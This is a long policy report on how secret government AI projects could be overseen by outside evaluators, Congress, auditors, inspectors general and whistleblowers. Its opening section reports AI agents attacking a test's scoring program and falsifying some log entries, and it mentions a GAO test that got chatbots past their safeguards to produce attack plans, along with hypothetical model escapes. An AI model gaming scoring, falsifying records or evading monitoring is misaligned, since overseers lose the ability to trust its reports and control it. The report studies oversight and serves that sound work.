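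The researchers expected to stay for two days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. It invited them back twice to make up for gaps in the data. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Without such a check, an outside evaluator has to trust the company's selection.

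Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal answers. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries. The cases the reviewers noticed were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An overseer who relies on a project's logs would need to know about such falsification. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had noted that public incident databases usually lack a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) because developers contribute voluntarily and consider such records sensitive. Wijk and colleagues had the raw reasoning in all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed and quoted some of it.

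The researchers could not read that much material by hand in six days, so they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyze it. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes in its analysis, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and might have deliberately misled the researchers. A cleared evaluator with a similar volume of records would face the same problem and would need another developer's model on the secure network to avoid relying on the one under investigation.

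OpenAI could redact the researchers' report, but the researchers secured a useful protection by including a statement at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. One marked deletion concerns how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also suggested changes of emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some of them. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so their work does not confirm it.

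### Which steps would survive classification

| Step in 2026 | Under classification |
|---|---|
| OpenAI invited three outside researchers | They would need clearances and the program's permission |
| They read raw transcripts and questioned nine OpenAI researchers | Possible, and the government could order a contractor to cooperate |
| They returned twice for missing data | Possible, if the data was not in a compartment closed to them |
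| They said whether the deletions mattered | Possible, if the agency agreed beforehand to release the statement |
| They published their findings and the terms of access | Cleared readers would get the report; the public might get a summary or nothing |
| Other people criticized the terms | Only cleared readers could do so |

Most of the fact-finding could still be done under classification, and some of it might be done better. The researchers in 2026 could not query the main model, whereas a government could give its own investigators a copy. Matching the researchers' speed would be harder. They reached their agreement with OpenAI 16 days after the end of the period they studied, but a new clearance commonly takes months. To move as quickly, a classified project would have to clear its investigators before anything went wrong.

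Other companies that run similar agents would lose the most, because they would learn what had failed only if the agency decided to tell them.

### The October incident practices

On October 16, CAISI, the NSA and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw on established cybersecurity methods and on CAISI's experience running secure tests.

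According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take, and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so it is broader than the one in California's law.

Under the practices, operators should bring in outside auditors, preserve the model and its surroundings as far as an investigation requires, and check that containment works before restarting any agents. They should report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as they can. A classified project could follow nearly all of this without revealing anything. But the operator's own senior leaders decide whether the risk is low enough to resume, and the NSA, which would receive the reports,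 is also a customer for the models. A Senate bill would make part of this reporting compulsory by giving the Pentagon's large AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents.

### Who can shut the evaluator out

Private evaluators depend on the developers they examine. The Associated Press notes that the large AI companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. METR and Redwood took no fee, which avoided one common conflict of interest, but OpenAI still decided which data they saw and could have declined to invite them back. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the government did not intend to rely on companies' word. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance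 and take enforcement action.

Clearance creates a similar dependence on the government, which can withdraw it. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had chaired its main scientific advisory committee until 1952. Under him the committee advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission's majority cited his character and associations, and he had admitted lying to security officers, so his advice was not the only issue. But the agency that ran the bomb program also decided whether one of its best-informed critics could keep access to its secrets. The energy secretary vacated the decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed.

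An evaluator who was denied a clearance today would have little recourse. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals may not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Congress could give an evaluator a legal right of access, as it did for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, or assign clearance decisions to an agency with no part in the project.

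If OpenAI had denied METR access, METR could have said so publicly the same day. Evaluators who lose a security clearance are still bound by their nondisclosure agreements and may be unable to explain what they were examining when the agency removed them.

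## Congressional committees and the Government Accountability Office

Members of Congress receive classified information by virtue of their office and need no clearance, so an agency cannot revoke one as it can an outside evaluator's. Their staff need clearances, and the executive branch still controls the files. Congress cannot ask about a program it has never heard of, so it has passed laws that require officials to report secret work.

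### The notification rules

The main phrase in these laws, "fully and currently informed", comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of Congress informed of its work. The CIA had no such duty at first. Its directors spoke informally to a few senior members of Congress, some of whom preferred not to know much. In 1975 a Senate investigation led by Frank Church exposed spying on Americans and plots to assassinate foreign leaders. The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976, and the House created its own in 1977.

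Under the National Security Act, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees fully and currently informed of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. Agency heads have a similar duty, qualified by "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. The act does not authorize them to withhold information on the ground that giving it to the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. Officials have nonetheless used the "due regard" language to limit how much they tell and to whom.

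Covert action, which means trying to influence events abroad while hiding the American role, has its own rules. The president must approve it in writing and normally report it to the intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight": both parties' leaders in each chamber, and the chair and ranking minority member of each committee. Since 2010 the president has had to give written reasons for limiting access and reconsider the limit within 180 days. The other committee members must get a general description of what was withheld.

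Training an AI model is not covert action, though secretly using one to sway a foreign election would be. The Gang of Eight rule covers only covert action, so it gives a president no authority to hide a model under development from the rest of the intelligence committees. A waived special access program would hide the model more effectively, because the Pentagon must inform only a different group of eight legislators, the senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees. Officials brief them orally, so the committees have no document to compare with the following year's account.

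### Which committee would have jurisdiction

A secret AI project would answer to different committees depending on where the president put it.

| Home of the project | Committees that oversee it | Appropriations subcommittees that fund it |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, outside the intelligence agencies | Armed Services | Defense |
| Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency | Armed Services, with the energy committees | Energy and water |
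| Commerce Department, which includes CAISI | Senate Commerce, House Science | Commerce, justice and science |
| CIA | Intelligence | Defense |
| NSA | Intelligence and Armed Services | Defense |

The commerce secretary is not one of the six officials who may create a special access program, so a special access project at the Commerce Department would need the president's authorization or a place in another department's program. Executive Order 14409 assigns work under the current testing scheme to the Treasury, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and Commerce, and no single congressional committee oversees all four.

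Officials can use divisions in committee jurisdiction to avoid questions. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a House Judiciary Committee hearing in April 2006 at which Attorney General Alberto Gonzales repeatedly said that the answers were classified. He held that classified intelligence matters belonged to the intelligence committees alone, although the Judiciary Committee oversaw his department. James Sensenbrenner, the Republican chairman, complained that his committee had been "put in the trash heap".

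In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee objected to "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programs that impede its oversight of space. In some cases, the defense committees have agreed to one-time access to military programs. A secret model trained by the Pentagon and used by the CIA could raise the same problem, with one set of members knowing how the Pentagon built it and another knowing how the CIA used it.

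Congress once avoided this problem with nuclear technology, which was also secret, by creating the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee had nine members from each chamber, oversaw both the military and civilian sides of the nuclear program, and could write legislation for both. It developed expertise, but it also became one of nuclear power's main advocates in Washington, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A single AI committee would know more about AI than other committees, but it might also come to share the goals of the project it was supposed to check.

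For 2027, the administration took the unusual route of requesting $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through reconciliation, a fast-track budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the armed services committees have jurisdiction over that part of the request, while the appropriations committees handle regular defense spending. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated". They had an interest in protecting their jurisdiction, but one-time funding would also give Congress fewer occasions to review the work each year. By early December the reconciliation bill appeared to have stalled, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

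### The surveillance briefings

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect communications and phone records inside the United States without the court orders that surveillance law normally required. Later that month officials began briefing the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees, and eventually a few other leaders. By the time the New York Times revealed part of the program in December 2005, officials had briefed members of Congress about 17 times.

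The members who attended could not bring in their own lawyers or engineers, or discuss the program with colleagues who had not been briefed. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the activities, let alone endorse them, without consulting staff or counsel. Rockefeller kept a sealed copy in the committee's secure offices, mainly as proof that he had objected.

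The limited briefings were also legally doubtful. In January 2006 the Congressional Research Service concluded that, if the program was intelligence collection rather than covert action, restricting notice to the Gang of Eight appeared inconsistent with the law. The administration maintained that it had met its obligations. The dispute had little practical effect by then, because the rest of Congress had already learned of the program from the press.

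Secrecy explains only part of Congress's inaction. Some of the briefed members supported the program, and in 2008, after two years of public argument, Congress authorized much of the surveillance under a new law. The law required a court to approve the general procedures and the executive to report to more committees. More members and outside lawyers could then examine the rules, and not all of them opposed the surveillance. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?* reports that Congress let the main authority, Section 702, expire on June 14, 2026, during a dispute over an unrelated voter-identification bill.

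Rockefeller's complaint would be even harder to answer for a secret AI project. Without a specialist's help, few members could judge a claim that a model had passed its safety tests, and the briefer would decide which weaknesses to mention.

### The detention study

From 2002, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and interrogated them with brutal methods, including waterboarding. It began briefing leaders of the congressional intelligence committees on the methods in September 2002, but did not brief the full Senate Intelligence Committee until September 6, 2006, hours before President Bush publicly acknowledged the detention program.

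Oversight improved once the Senate Intelligence Committee could read the documents for itself. In March 2009 it voted 14 to 1 to study the CIA's detention and interrogation program. Over the next few years its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a report of more than 6,700 pages. They identified 119 detainees, at least 26 of whom the CIA had held wrongly by its own standards. The committee concluded that the interrogation methods were not an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had repeatedly given the White House, the Justice Department and Congress inaccurate information about them.

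The CIA controlled how committee staff could review the records. Staff had to read them in a building the agency had leased in Virginia, on a computer network it had set up. Agency contractors screened the documents first, which greatly increased the cost. In 2010, CIA personnel removed more than 900 documents or pages that staff could already access.

CIA personnel later searched the committee's side of the network because they suspected the staff had obtained an internal CIA review that the agency had not meant to share. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, denounced the search on the Senate floor in March 2014. The agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained or arranged access to the network, and CIA Director John Brennan apologized. But a review board recommended no discipline, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. A committee that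 studied a secret AI model on the developer's computers would face the same risk, because the developer could see which tests it ran and which records it opened.

The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, after eight months of argument with the executive over deletions. The full report is still classified. The study also had weaknesses, because Republicans had withdrawn from the work in 2009 and the staff interviewed no CIA officials, partly because a criminal investigation was under way. The CIA accepted some criticisms but insisted that the program had produced valuable intelligence.

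Even so, the study led Congress in 2015 to restrict interrogators across the government to methods in the Army's manual. But the committee took almost six years to study a program that President Obama had already ended. AI developers would replace several generations of models in that time. An after-the-fact study could still lead to better rules, but it could not stop a dangerous release.

### What the Government Accountability Office may audit

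Committees can also draw on the expertise of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Intelligence agencies have not given its auditors access comparable to what the naval reactor program gave them. *GAO Says It Will Forego Oversight of Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2006) quotes a GAO official's 2001 statement that the office had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s, when it gave up because the agency did not provide enough information. In 2006 the GAO said it had the authority for such work but lacked cooperation, and would do it only if one of the intelligence committees asked.

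The executive branch argued that Congress had given the job of overseeing intelligence agencies to the intelligence committees. The GAO also has a weak legal remedy, because it can sue most agencies that refuse it records, but not for records that the president says concern foreign intelligence.

In 2010 Congress required the director of national intelligence to write rules on the GAO's access. Under the resulting 2011 directive, agencies were to cooperate and not refuse requests automatically. But the directive generally barred reviews of "core" intelligence work, which it defined to include collection, analysis, counterintelligence and funding. This gave the GAO weaker access than some members of Congress had wanted, but the Obama administration had opposed anything stronger.

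The GAO's recent intelligence work mostly concerns subjects that those limits don't cover. The Senate Intelligence Committee cites a December 2025 GAO report on unreliable security clearance data, and it directs the office to audit how intelligence agencies help screen Chinese applicants for student and research visas. If an intelligence agency ran a secret AI project, auditors could probably examine its construction contracts and staff clearances, but the agency could argue that the model and the money spent on training it were part of its core work. The GAO would probably learn more if the Pentagon or the Energy Department ran the same project, because it has a longer record of access there.

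The GAO has far more freedom to test products that anyone can use. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported on November 18 that federal investigators had developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the chatbots' safeguards. The test does not show whether such a plan would have worked or how much it added to what the investigators could have found elsewhere. But the developers can dispute the results and repair their safeguards, and other researchers can repeat the test. If the government had kept the models secret, the GAO would have needed permission to use them, and the public might never have heard the results.

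### Briefings from the companies

Committees can also get information directly from AI companies, as long as private companies build the leading models. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff about new models with advanced hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, the companies discussed the threat to power, water and other critical infrastructure, as well as Chinese efforts to copy American models. OpenAI said it had briefed other House and Senate committees that week.

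Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public at the time, so Congress heard about a powerful system before most people could use it. But the staff learned only what the companies chose to tell them, and they could not test those claims during a briefing. Another session that month seems to have made more of an impression. It showed members how models whose safeguards users had defeated could help plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative Andy Ogles, a Republican, said afterward that Congress was "light years behind".

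Direct contact became riskier for the companies on November 20, when President Trump signed an order on federal contractors. Higham's *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (2026) explains that contractors must tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep internal deliberations confidential. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) reports that companies could lose their contracts and future government work if they disobey.

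An AI company that sells models to an agency is a contractor, so the order would apply if a committee asked the company about the NSA's tests, even if the information was unclassified. The White House presents the order as protection for companies that it says Congress has harassed and for the president's privileges, which presidents of both parties have claimed. But under the order, the executive branch also learns what Congress is looking into before Congress gets an answer.

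### The 2027 intelligence bills

Congress sets policy for the intelligence agencies in a yearly authorization bill. The Senate committee approved its version for 2027 by 14 votes to 3 on May 20, 2026, and the House committee approved a different one in July. The Senate version contains eleven sections on AI, some of which would give Congress or outside researchers a better view:

- The director of national intelligence would report novel uses of AI to the intelligence committees before any intelligence agency deployed them.
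- The director would review how agencies use AI in choosing targets for lethal force, and report to the committees.
- The NSA's AI Security Center would offer companies and academics a research test-bed, including for tests of models before release.
- The committees and the president would get an assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed exports of certain AI technology, including the weights of American models.

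Reports on novel uses come closest to covering a secret AI project, but they would be required only for a planned deployment, so an agency could spend years training a model before any report was due. The requirement would also apply only to intelligence agencies, so a Pentagon project outside those agencies could escape it. *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes the test-bed mainly as help for American firms that want to prevent foreign hackers or weapons developers from misusing their models, not as a check on the government's own systems.

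The House Intelligence Committee (2026) wants significantly more money for agencies to use frontier models, a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, and more information sharing on AI threats and safety. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, said the committee's bill has a particularly strong focus on the global AI race. Committee members can support a technology and still supervise it, but they may be slower to publicize failures in a program they pushed agencies to adopt.

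Both bills also deal with budgets. The House bill would forbid intelligence agencies to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees, a response to the Rush fraud. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) quotes the bill's description of the amount of money missing from the agencies' budget documents as "significant", which suggests that the problem extends beyond one dishonest officer. The Senate bill would require secure computer systems for preparing, spending and reporting the intelligence budget. These would protect the figures from spies without obliging agencies to disclose more of them. The Senate committee's explanation of its bill lists no ban like the one in the House bill.

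Another part of the Senate bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would repeal or trim 18 provisions, most of which require reports or briefings. These cover subjects such as software licensing and mineral investments, and none is mainly about AI. Cutting them could give staff time for more important work.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025) shows that the House passed the previous year's act as part of the annual defense bill, and the new act could pass the same way. Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the final defense bill in late November. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

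### What committees can force

Committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, but an administration can resist for a long time. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021, after a change of president. A company usually has less reason to fight in court, though the new order could force a contractor to choose between complying with a subpoena and keeping its government business.

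Congress can cut off a program's money quickly if its members agree to. In 2003 it ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data. A classified annex to the law let some of the tools continue under intelligence agencies, so the public saw only part of the decision. Around the same time, the Senate Intelligence Committee tried for two years to cancel an expensive spy satellite program, reportedly a stealthy design called Misty, but the appropriators and the House kept it going. Members who thought the program wasteful could hardly campaign against it because they could not say publicly what it was.

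The amount of material is another obstacle. The intelligence agencies have asked for $132 billion for 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. Each intelligence committee has only a few dozen staff to check how they would spend it. Members also serve on other committees and run for reelection. Before the Senate voted on war with Iraq in October 2002, every senator could read the 92-page classified estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six had read past the summary.

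Congress also has too few people who understand the technology. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, though the GAO has since rebuilt some of that capacity. Just Security's 2021 essay *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community* argues that asking for more detail would not help much. Committees usually check whether a program has met its planned cost, schedule and requirements, which suits satellites better than AI. The essay recommends that agencies and committees develop more flexible measures together, and that committees act more like a company's board, which sets direction and leaves daily management to others.

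That approach suits ordinary research, where a missed milestone may mean only that the staff learned something. It is riskier for safety, because a board depends on honest reports from management. The A-12's managers gave their overseers misleading accounts, as did the CIA about its interrogation program. An agency that helped choose its own measures could also leave out those that might make it look bad. Committees could let researchers change their schedule while still requiring fixed reports of escapes, failed safeguards and disabled monitoring.

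Party loyalty may matter more than expertise. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, tried to amend the classified part of the intelligence bill because of activities that troubled him. The Republican chairman ruled that the amendments had missed a deadline, and the committee upheld his ruling by 9 votes to 8, along party lines. Wyden said he had submitted them five days before the meeting and could not recall a similar refusal in more than 25 years on the committee. Outsiders cannot judge whether his concerns were justified, because he is not allowed to describe the activities.

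Members sometimes criticize presidents of their own party, as Sensenbrenner did in 2006. The committee's 14 to 3 vote for the whole bill shows that the parties can still cooperate on secret matters. Divided government gives a committee's majority more reason to investigate, but it also gives officials more reason to fear leaks and to say less. Democrats will take over both chambers in January 2027. The Los Angeles Times reports that the White House counsel has already told agencies to get approval from his office and the legislative affairs office before agreeing to appear before Congress.

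## Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Congressional committees oversee secret work better when somebody inside the agency can tell them where to look. Inspectors general do this as part of their job, auditing and investigating an agency from within and reporting to both its head and Congress. Whistleblowers are employees and contractors who report wrongdoing at some risk to their careers.

Twelve inspectors general share responsibility for the 18 US intelligence agencies. The CIA and the NSA each have their own. The intelligence community as a whole has also had an inspector general since 2010. Christopher Fox, who now holds the post, can examine matters that involve more than one agency.

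### Access on paper and in practice

Under the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, Fox may see any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors and any record related to his duties, a power METR's researchers did not have over OpenAI. An agency can't refuse merely because the material is classified or held in a compartment. Fox can take sworn statements and subpoena documents from companies, but he must use ordinary requests to get documents from other parts of the government. The director of national intelligence must act against anyone who fails to cooperate, and a contractor can lose its contract.

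FAS's *DoD* (2017) describes a Pentagon directive that gives the department's internal intelligence overseers complete access to special access programs, but says outsiders can't tell how well this oversight works.

Twice a year, Fox must send the director a report on his inquiries, the serious problems he found, and whether he got all the information he needed. The director has 30 days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If Fox learns of a particularly serious problem, he must report it to the director immediately, and the director has seven days to tell the committees.

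The *Semiannual Report* (2026) of the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, which covers October 2025 to March 2026, describes "substantive delays" in getting information. The office cannot search most agencies' computer systems itself, so it has to ask staff there for records, and those staff may work for the people under investigation.

The office issued no subpoenas in those six months. It completed 11 investigations and fully upheld the allegations in two. One involved fraudulent professional certificates, and the other an employee who promoted a private business on a Top Secret computer system. The public version describes no continuing reviews that are mainly about AI, though one concerns an unnamed sensitive program. In 2019 Fox's predecessor Michael Atkinson warned that agencies planned to spend heavily on AI but showed little sign of investing in overseeing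 it. He feared an "accountability deficit", according to the defense journalist Nathan Strout.

### How an agency head can stop an inquiry

The U.S. Code (2021) lets the director of national intelligence bar the inspector general from starting, continuing or finishing an inquiry if the director considers this necessary to protect "vital national security interests". Within seven days the director must send the intelligence committees a statement of reasons, which may be classified, and the inspector general can send them comments on it. The committees can then hold hearings or threaten the agency's budget, but the law gives them no power to overrule the director.

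Another section of the U.S. Code gives the CIA director a similar power, which also covers subpoenas. The Code gives the secretary of homeland security a broader power to stop an inquiry involving sensitive information to prevent "a significant impairment to the interests of the United States". Congress may also hear about it later, because the secretary has seven days to notify the inspector general, who then has 30 days to tell Congress.

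The defense and treasury secretaries can also halt certain inquiries. The heads of all three departments that Executive Order 14409 directed to set up the classified AI testing scheme can therefore stop their own inspectors general from examining parts of it. Using this power is risky because they would have to explain themselves to Congress. An agency takes less risk by responding slowly to requests for records, because a delay triggers no notice within seven days. Fox must alert the committees if he cannot get important documents, but only after exhausting every alternative.

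### The CIA's own review of interrogation

In January 2003 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, began reviewing the agency's secret detention program. A prisoner had died in CIA custody two months earlier, and Helgerson had heard that interrogators had threatened another with a handgun and a power drill. His staff conducted more than 100 interviews and read about 38,000 pages of documents.

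Helgerson reported in May 2004 that interrogators had gone beyond what the Justice Department had approved. They had waterboarded prisoners far more often than the department's legal advice anticipated, one of them 183 times, and had used much more water. He found no evidence that the plots the CIA learned about from prisoners had been imminent. The CIA director, George Tenet, suspended the harsh methods within weeks and asked for new legal advice. The leaders of the intelligence committees received the report that summer.

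This was a success for internal oversight. Helgerson investigated one of the government's most closely held programs while it was running, years before the Senate committee began its study. But the CIA later resumed harsh interrogations under new legal opinions. Most members of the intelligence committees did not see his report until 2006, and the public did not get a reasonably full version until 2009. In 2007 a later CIA director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office, which some members of Congress saw as an attempt to intimidate it.

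Fox (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told the House Intelligence Committee that an inspector general with law enforcement powers could have been the "missing institutional safeguard" in earlier abuses. Helgerson's experience as the CIA's inspector general only partly supports this claim. He found the problem and told the people in charge, but he could not stop them from continuing.

### The dismissals of January 2025

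On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued.

In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. She declined to reinstate the eight, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The same notice rule covers Fox's post. It requires a president to explain a dismissal and gives Congress time to object, but an inspector general who is about to report that a prized AI model is dangerous would know that the president could still dismiss them.

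### From complaint to committee

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives people with secret information a lawful way to reach Congress. Despite its name, it originally contained no specific protection against reprisals, as DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a history for the Congressional Research Service, points out. For complaints to Fox's office, the procedure now works as follows:

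1. An employee of an intelligence agency, someone on assignment there, or an employee of one of its contractors writes to the inspector general. Former employees may report matters from their time in the job.
2. The complainant confirms that they intend to tell Congress. The inspector general then has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is an "urgent concern" and appears credible.
3. If it passes, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
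4. If the inspector general does not find it credible or passes it on inaccurately, the complainant may contact the committees directly. They must first send the director a statement of the complaint and then follow the director's security instructions.

The inspector general must tell the complainant about each action within three days. Courts may not review what the inspector general or the director does. The complainant may tell the committees at any time that the complaint exists and when it was filed, but not what it contains.

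An urgent concern can be a serious problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy. Making a false statement to Congress about an important fact, willfully withholding such a fact from Congress, and punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern also qualify.

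Fox's office received seven complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, and none had reached the committees through this procedure by the end of March. Three did not meet the definition, two came from ineligible people, one was withdrawn, and one was still open. In one of the rejected cases, the complainant had no firsthand knowledge of the officials' intentions and no documents to support the claim, and compartmentation makes such gaps likely. The office received more evidence in that case after its 14 days had run out.

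### Where complaints stall

In 2019 an intelligence employee filed a complaint alleging that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president, in a July 25 phone call, to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent. On August 26 he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, and it stalled in Maguire's office.

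Maguire had seven days to forward the complaint to Congress. DeVine recounts that Maguire instead asked the White House counsel's office whether executive privilege covered the call, and was told that much of the material was privileged. Maguire's office also asked the Justice Department for an opinion. The department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that he did not have to send the complaint to Congress because the call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Atkinson disagreed because the director was responsible for helping to protect elections from foreign interference.

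Atkinson told the committees in September that the complaint existed. Maguire forwarded it on September 25, about three weeks late, after the White House had released its record of the call. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In April 2020 Trump gave notice that he was dismissing Atkinson and immediately put him on leave. Congress has since restricted such leave too, and a president must now normally give 15 days' notice and reasons before imposing it.

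In March 2022, Congress gave inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what is an urgent concern. In December 2022, it also broadened the definition by dropping the requirements that the matter involve classified information and fall under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence.

These changes would make the Justice Department's 2019 argument much harder to repeat, but a director could still refuse to forward a complaint and claim privilege. The law lets complainants go directly to the committees if the inspector general rejects or misreports their complaint, but it has no such provision for complaints that the inspector general accepts and the director withholds.

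A complaint can also be delayed while the complainant waits for security instructions. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had not reached Congress after about eight months. The complainant's lawyer accused Gabbard's office of holding up the instructions. The office called the allegations baseless. Some congressional leaders saw the complaint soon after the report.

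Fox described a third kind of delay in his statement for the closed House hearing on June 24, 2026. In January he had received a complaint about an agency that was investigating members of the director's staff. One of his investigators asked that agency's inspector general about related work. The office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had begun reviewing the same matter eight days earlier. When Fox had to decide on the 14th day, he was not confident that his team had the evidence it needed. Fox did not name the agency, and his statement gives only his side.

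Fox asked Congress for criminal investigators who could preserve evidence and compel testimony, as a proposed bill, the Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act, would provide. He said 25 other inspectors general already have such powers. These powers would have helped in some of his examples, including one in which a contractor looked up 159 people's security files without permission. Fox's office could not interview the contractor for 16 months because it had to coordinate with the FBI first. The powers would help less when another inspector general doesn't share information. Fox's semiannual report contains better remedies for that problem, including secure direct access to agencies' records and binding rules on how inspectors general work together.

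### Whether an unsafe AI model would qualify

The law does not mention AI, and no public case has tested whether a finding that a model is unsafe would count as an urgent concern. That probably depends on who runs the project and what the complainant reports.

| Report | Likely result |
|---|---|
| NSA officials deliberately hid a model's escape from its test network from the committees | Qualifies, because officials withheld an important fact from Congress |
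| CIA staff turned off a model's monitoring to meet a deadline | Probably qualifies as a serious deficiency in an intelligence activity |
| A CIA tester thinks managers have accepted too much risk | Probably fails as a difference of opinion about policy |
| A CAISI tester finds that a commercial model is dangerous | Probably fails, because CAISI is not an intelligence agency |

A finding that a model is unsafe usually combines a measurement with a judgment about how much danger is acceptable, and the measurement is easier to defend. A tester who reports that a model got past its controls in 12 of 100 trials, and that managers told congressional committees it never had, is describing a false statement to Congress, but may only be disagreeing with the managers if the complaint is that 12 is too many. Written safety limits would help complainants because it is easier to show that managers broke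 a rule than that they made an unwise decision.

NSA employees may file complaints about the agency's tests of commercial models, but officials could argue that assessing a company's product is security work, not an intelligence activity. The inspector general would now decide that question. The office would also need AI specialists who could judge the evidence within two weeks.

Whether a contractor's employee can raise an urgent concern also depends on which agency the contractor works for. In one of the seven recent cases, a complainant alleged that a defense contractor had used Top Secret information in products it sold to foreign militaries. Fox's office could not treat this as an urgent concern because the complainant's employer was not an intelligence contractor, so it referred the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. Engineers on a secret AI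 project that the Pentagon ran outside its intelligence agencies would face the same obstacle.

### The NSA staff who complained about Trailblazer

In 2002 three former NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that the NSA's Trailblazer program was wasting money. Diane Roark, who had monitored the NSA for the House Intelligence Committee, joined the complaint. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, gave information to the auditors, who criticized the program in a 2004 report.

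In July 2007 armed FBI agents searched the homes of the four who had signed the complaint, looking for the source of the New York Times' report on warrantless surveillance. Prosecutors never charged any of the four. Agents searched Drake's home that November, and in 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten felony counts, including some under the Espionage Act, a 1917 law on disclosing defense secrets. The next year prosecutors dropped the felony counts, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for exceeding his authorized use of a computer. The judge sentenced him to probation and community service.

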